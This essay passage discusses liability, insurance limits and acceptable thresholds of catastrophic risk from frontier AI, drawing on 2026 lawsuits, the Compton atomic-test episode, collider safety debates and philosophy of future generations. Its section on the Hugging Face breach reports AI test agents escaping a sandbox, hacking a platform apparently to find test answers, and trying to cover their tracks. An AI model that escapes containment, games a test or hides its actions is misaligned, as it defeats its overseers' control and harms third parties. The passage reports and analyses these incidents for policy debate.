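A harm can also be too large for anyone to pay for. Anthropic filed the registration statement for its share offering with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. In it, the company wrote that after a catastrophic AI incident, no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity or expertise to provide enough cover. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the passage. Athrappully reports that the non-profits now suing the company cite a filing of 10 November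 for the same point.

In this statement, Anthropic warned investors that its insurance might not cover such an incident, in which case part of the loss would fall on the victims or on taxpayers. The warning is not a prediction that one will happen, since companies going public list almost everything that could go wrong, partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits.

OpenAI had similar trouble insuring smaller sums. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cites a Financial Times report that insurers had refused OpenAI comprehensive cover and that it had obtained only about $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks. Insurers usually rely on pooling many risks that are unlikely to materialise together, but the harms from copies of one model are too closely linked to pool in this way.

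A company that cannot pay for the damage it might cause also has less reason to be careful. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of doing $100 trillion of damage, roughly a year of the world's economic output. The expected damage is $100 billion. A company worth $2 trillion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $2 billion, and it has no financial reason to spend more than $2 billion on prevention. Japanese law made the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant strictly liable without any upper limit. The claims after the 2011 accident still far exceeded what the company could pay, and the government had to use public money to keep the company operating.

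Some victims will never find out who harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had developed tumours because their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy, but the women could not tell which firm had made the pills. The Supreme Court of California let them recover damages from each manufacturer they sued in proportion to its share of the market. That solution depends on knowing that the product caused the illness, whereas a patient harmed when hackers disable a hospital may never learn whether the hackers used an AI model.

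Even good statistics may not help a victim prove that AI caused her harm. Suppose hospitals would suffer 100 serious attacks a year without AI and 120 with it. Any particular attack then has a one in six chance of being due to AI. A civil court normally asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so all 120 victims would lose their cases, and the developers would pay nothing for the 20 extra attacks.

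The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a remedy for harms too large to compensate. When a company causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, courts would add punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked. If we expect one $10 trillion catastrophe for every 10,000 such accidents, each accident should cost the company an extra $1 billion. The company would then pay while it still exists and people are alive to collect. But a court would have to estimate how close an accident came to disaster, with evidence no better than a regulator has, and paying would not give the company a right to impose the larger risk.

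### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, was an accident of this kind. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit software flaws, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to the internet.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises Hugging Face's published reconstruction of the hack. An agent escaped the sandbox and then used two flaws in the platform's dataset-processing software. The company's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and think the agent was looking for the answers to its test. It opened five datasets related to such tests. Hugging Face reported no effect on other customers' models or data.

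According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, outside researchers at METR and Redwood Research concluded that about 700 agents took part in the breach and tried to cover their tracks. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot".

The financial damage seems to have been modest, and Hugging Face, the only company with an obvious claim, indicated that it would not sue. Ordinary liability law therefore had little to apply to. The lawsuits that followed came from people who had suffered little or no direct loss and were mainly worried about the next incident.

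### Who is suing, and for whom

The table lists the main cases in which plaintiffs ask American courts to restrict what developers may build or test. No report up to early December describes a ruling in any of these cases on whether the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

| Filed in 2026 | Plaintiff | Defendant | Order sought | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Florida's attorney general | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Since September, no new models without outside oversight | Request pending on 12 November |
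| 29 September | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit | OpenAI | No access to other people's computers without permission | OpenAI says the case has no merit |
| 14 October | Eight state attorneys general, each in their own state | OpenAI | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values | Under way in mid-November |
| 12 November | Four non-profits | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division | No models more capable than each company's best | No ruling found by 13 November |
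| 16 November | California's attorney general | OpenAI | Safer testing, and surrender of profits from unlawful practices | No ruling at the time of filing |

Florida's case against OpenAI initially focused on ChatGPT's users. In his *Complaint* (2026), Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier accuses OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe when, he alleges, it has encouraged suicides and helped mass shooters. He says he is acting "in the public interest" and wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the claims, so a court may have to decide whether strict liability applies to a chatbot. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reports that Uthmeier widened the case on 28 September by asking for a temporary order against new models without independent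 safeguards. He argued that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology, according to Walker and Lotz (2026) in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI the next day over the Hugging Face hack. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports that the group does not claim to have been hacked itself. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided that "somebody" had to sue after Hugging Face declined. The group relies on California's ban on unauthorised computer access and its Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties ask a court to stop unlawful business practices.

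A private plaintiff under that law must have lost money or property. The group says it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the breach. This argument may succeed, because the Supreme Court of California held in 2023 that an organisation can count staff time spent countering an unlawful practice as such a loss. But the group would then have standing because of the harm to its budget, when its real complaint is about the danger to everyone else.

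The four non-profits that sued in November (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) also use the Unfair Competition Law, but ask for much more. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the non-profits call unlawful, including the pursuit of superintelligence and the release of systems that can escape their developers' control. The non-profits rely heavily on executives' statements, such as Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". These statements are evidence of what executives believe, but they do not establish that the probability is right or that building the systems breaks the law.

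In a statement reproduced by the Orlando Advocate, Phil Aroneanu of the Irreplaceable Education Fund said that the freeze should last until the technology is under control and "the American people have a say". His group therefore objects that the companies have accepted the risk without authority, but does not claim that nobody could ever accept it. This position is closer to the call for a superintelligence ban than to an absolute limit, and it leaves out people in other countries.

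California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI four days later. In a statement quoted by CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. According to IBTimes UK, Bonta alleges that OpenAI told his investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 cases. He also alleges that an agent escaped again on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, and that the training run continued for two hours after the company's systems detected the escape.

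According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a problem that every major AI company has found. It also said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Other companies have had incidents too, so the claim about being singled out has some basis in fact, but those incidents are a better reason to sue more companies than to drop the case.

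Bonta also asks for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted every customer OpenAI misled. The orders to change OpenAI's testing matter more, because they can prevent harm that no payment could repair.

Voters in Florida and California elected Uthmeier and Bonta, so they have a better claim to speak for the public than the non-profits, which are informal representatives in Salkin's sense. But the two officials' authority stops at their state borders. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that Bonta cites the intrusion into Australian government websites, but Australians did not vote for him and he cannot seek compensation for them.

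Under California law, a public nuisance is something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that the potential harm from OpenAI's unsafe testing outweighs its social value. A judge who accepted that argument would be weighing risks against benefits, much as a regulator does, and might rule differently on a safer or more useful experiment.

Some customers want the opposite result. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit claiming that the companies illegally coordinated to slow AI development, which could harm people who pay for subscriptions. One court could therefore tell developers to stop while another forbids them to agree to slow down, and neither court would have been asked how much risk to humanity is too much.

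### Compton and the first atomic test

Scientists faced that question before the first atomic test, in New Mexico in July 1945. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller had wondered whether the heat of an atomic bomb could start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the sea and burn up the world. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who ran much of the early bomb research.

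In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. By her account, he said that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The world had about 2.3 billion people during the project, so a risk at his limit amounted to almost 7,000 expected deaths.

There are good reasons to doubt the number. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, later insisted there had never been any such chance, because the air loses heat too fast for the reaction to spread. Compton's 1956 memoir contains no figure. In it, he recalls deciding with Oppenheimer that nobody should make the bomb unless the physicists could firmly conclude that it would not ignite the air or the sea. He says it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run such a risk.

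Compton's memoir is more useful than the interview for understanding absolute limits. Compton believed that he was racing Hitler, a far worse rival than any that AI companies describe, and he still thought that the race could not justify gambling with everyone's life. But he and a few colleagues decided in secret when the calculations were good enough. In 1946, the year after the test, Teller and two others wrote up the case that the atmosphere would not ignite. They found it convincing but recommended further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

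Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI safety, proposed in 2025 that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a superintelligence escapes human control. Compton's colleagues could calculate how fast hot nitrogen loses energy, but nobody has comparable equations for whether a model will obey its developers, so an AI company's figure would mostly reflect its staff's opinions. Amodei's estimate of 25 per cent is over 80,000 times Compton's reported limit, although it refers to the chance of AI going very badly, which need not mean that everyone dies.

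### Kent's criticism of collider safety

The question came up again in 1999, before a new particle collider opened at Brookhaven in New York State. Some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself until nothing else was left. Two groups of physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon. From such evidence, one group derived an upper limit of two in 100 million on the chance of disaster.

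In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), the physicist Adrian Kent argued that this limit was much less reassuring than it sounded. With six billion people alive, it allowed up to 120 expected deaths, and another group's most conservative limit allowed 60,000. No laboratory would get permission for an experiment that was certain to kill 120 strangers. Kent thought the scientists had treated a small probability as negligible without multiplying it by what was at stake.

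He then asked what limit would be consistent with existing policy on radiation. He found that the chance of catastrophe should be no more than about one in a million billion per year, even if one gives no weight to future generations and makes generous assumptions about tolerance for risk. The table compares this limit with other figures, using today's population.

| Chance that everyone dies | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
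|---|---|
| One in a million billion per year, Kent's figure | One every 125,000 years |
| Two in 100 million, the collider limit he criticised | 160 |
| One in a million per year | 8,000 per year |
| Three in a million, Compton's reported limit | 24,000 |
| 1% | 80 million |

The physicists had a fair answer. Their figures were the most that the evidence from space could rule out, and theory gave strong reasons to think that the true risk was far lower or zero. But that answer requires confidence in the theory. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed how the chance of a mistake can matter more than the calculated risk:

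P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a safety argument implies a risk of one in a billion, but has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious error, in which case the risk would be one in 1,000. The total risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Experts do make such errors. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT instead of the predicted six million, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute little.

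Kent's limit of one in a million billion would forbid any AI system for which a serious chance of catastrophe is plausible, because no argument about a frontier model is nearly reliable enough to support a figure that low. Kent also recommended that people agree on an acceptable limit well before an experiment and involve experts with no stake in the experiment. That advice would help even if his figure is much too strict.

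### People who do not yet exist

All these figures count only people now alive. The 8,000 expected deaths a year from a one-in-a-million risk are far fewer than the more than one million road deaths. But if humanity survived for another million years with 100 million births a year, 100 trillion people would be born. A one-in-a-million chance of destroying that future would mean an expected loss of 100 million lives, 12,500 times as many as when only people now alive are counted.

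In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compares peace with a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the smaller war. Parfit thinks it is between the two wars, because the survivors of the smaller one could rebuild civilisation and their descendants could live on for a very long time.

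Others reply that a person who never exists loses nothing and so has no complaint. Contractualists find it especially hard to take such people into account, since their theory depends on what each individual could object to. But extinction would harm the living in ways beyond shortening their lives, because many work for children, causes or traditions that they hope will outlast them.

Public authorities already make some decisions for people not yet born. American rules for the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain set limits, lasting a million years, on the radiation dose to people living nearby. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review public bodies' decisions and recommend changes but cannot block them. The unborn authorized neither arrangement, and they cannot appoint, correct or dismiss the proxies who decide for them. This is a reason for proxies to use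 their power sparingly.

### The case for an absolute limit

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argues that nobody may risk humanity's existence, least of all to improve a life that is already bearable. He accepts that people may gamble with their own lives and that a statesman may sometimes risk his nation's existence to save it from destruction. But he argues that humanity has no right to end itself, even though individuals may have a right to take their own lives, so even a unanimous vote of everyone alive could not authorise that risk.

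A less ambitious reason for a limit is that some disasters are irreversible. Societies normally learn how much risk to accept by making mistakes. Aviation regulators based their limits on past crashes, and the first users of a technology are often harmed before it becomes safer for later ones. No one would be left to learn from a disaster that killed everyone, so the limit would have to be right the first time.

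Extinction would also remove the accountability that makes proxies acceptable. Courts can review a trustee's conduct, voters can dismiss a government, and an assembly can explain itself to the people it spoke for. Each arrangement depends on people being alive afterwards to object. Proxies who risk everyone's survival know that if they fail, nobody will be left to hold them to account. A legislature could still question them beforehand, but it would lose its main sanction. A legitimate proxy also holds authority on the understanding that people can take it back, which is hard to reconcile with a decision that could leave nobody to do so.

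This last argument does not depend on whether future people count, so it should persuade some readers who reject Parfit's view. It also applies to disasters short of extinction. If an AI system, or a small group using one, gained permanent control over everyone else, billions of people would survive but none of them could hold the decision-makers to account.

### The case against

A rule that forbade any chance of extinction would forbid every action. In 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the length of time humans have survived to estimate that natural causes almost certainly have less than a one in 14,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. The true figure may be far lower, but it is not zero, and most large decisions slightly change the chance of a war or a pandemic. A usable rule must therefore allow some chance of extinction, and its defenders have to say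 how much.

It would also be strange to let even a tiny difference in extinction risk outweigh every other good. Suppose a government could cure malaria by a method that raised the chance of extinction from one in a billion to two in a billion. With eight billion people alive, the extra risk equals eight expected deaths, while malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year. Someone who gives great weight to future people might still refuse, but most people would think the refusal cruel.

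Refusing AI could itself be risky. AI might help to detect a new virus early or prevent a nuclear war, and a country that held back might let a less careful one take the lead. As Bostrom argues, a ban would also keep new treatments from people who are dying now. Nozick thinks that if society stops a person with epilepsy from driving because he might have a seizure, it should compensate him for the disadvantage. He limits this duty to ordinary and important activities, so AI companies would have a weak claim to compensation for a ban. Sick people who lost a realistic hope of treatment might have a stronger claim.

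Jonas's view is compatible with much of this. He would forbid gambling with humanity's survival for the sake of wealth or longer lives, but would perhaps allow a gamble that made survival more likely. There would then be a strict limit on which reasons could justify the gamble, but the acceptable probability of disaster could vary.

### What would decide between them

On that version, the dispute turns partly on facts. Let *R* be the chance that something other than AI destroys humanity if nobody builds superintelligence, *f* the share of that danger that superintelligence would remove, and *a* the chance that building it destroys humanity first. Building it improves the odds of survival only if

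*a* < *fR* / (1 − (1 − *f*)*R*).

| Chance of extinction from other causes | Highest acceptable AI risk if AI removes half of it | If AI removes a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 11% | 2.4% |

These limits are thousands of times looser than Compton's reported figure for all but the smallest dangers, and far stricter than the 97 per cent that Bostrom's simplest calculation allows. A developer who thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone could argue that building it improves humanity's chance of survival only if they also believed that humanity is in great danger without it.

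The formula compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but the stronger case for restraint is usually for waiting. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord guesses that engineered pandemics have about a one in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, or roughly a third of a percentage point per decade. If ten years of safety research cut the risk from AI from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, as in the choice Noetel put to Australians, waiting would lower that risk by 4.5 percentage points and add much less than one point of risk from other dangers. Waiting would be a mistake only if those other dangers were more than ten times as large as Ord thinks, or if the delay itself made AI more dangerous. Evidence about what developers and governments do during a pause would therefore help more than further argument about the value of survival.

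Facts alone cannot settle whether long life or great wealth justifies adding to the risk of extinction. Someone who counts only living people can treat extinction as eight billion deaths and weigh it against other deaths. Someone who also counts everyone who might be born will hardly ever accept that trade-off. Someone persuaded by the argument about accountability will doubt that anyone has the authority to accept it on other people's behalf.

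These philosophical differences matter most when the risk is small. At one in a billion, people who disagree about future generations will reach different decisions, and a regulator would have to choose between them. If the risk were 1 per cent, Compton, Kent and Jonas would all tell a developer who wanted to make people richer to stop. The disagreement about tiny risks could affect the decision only after someone had shown that the risk from frontier AI is tiny, and whoever wants to go ahead should have to show it.
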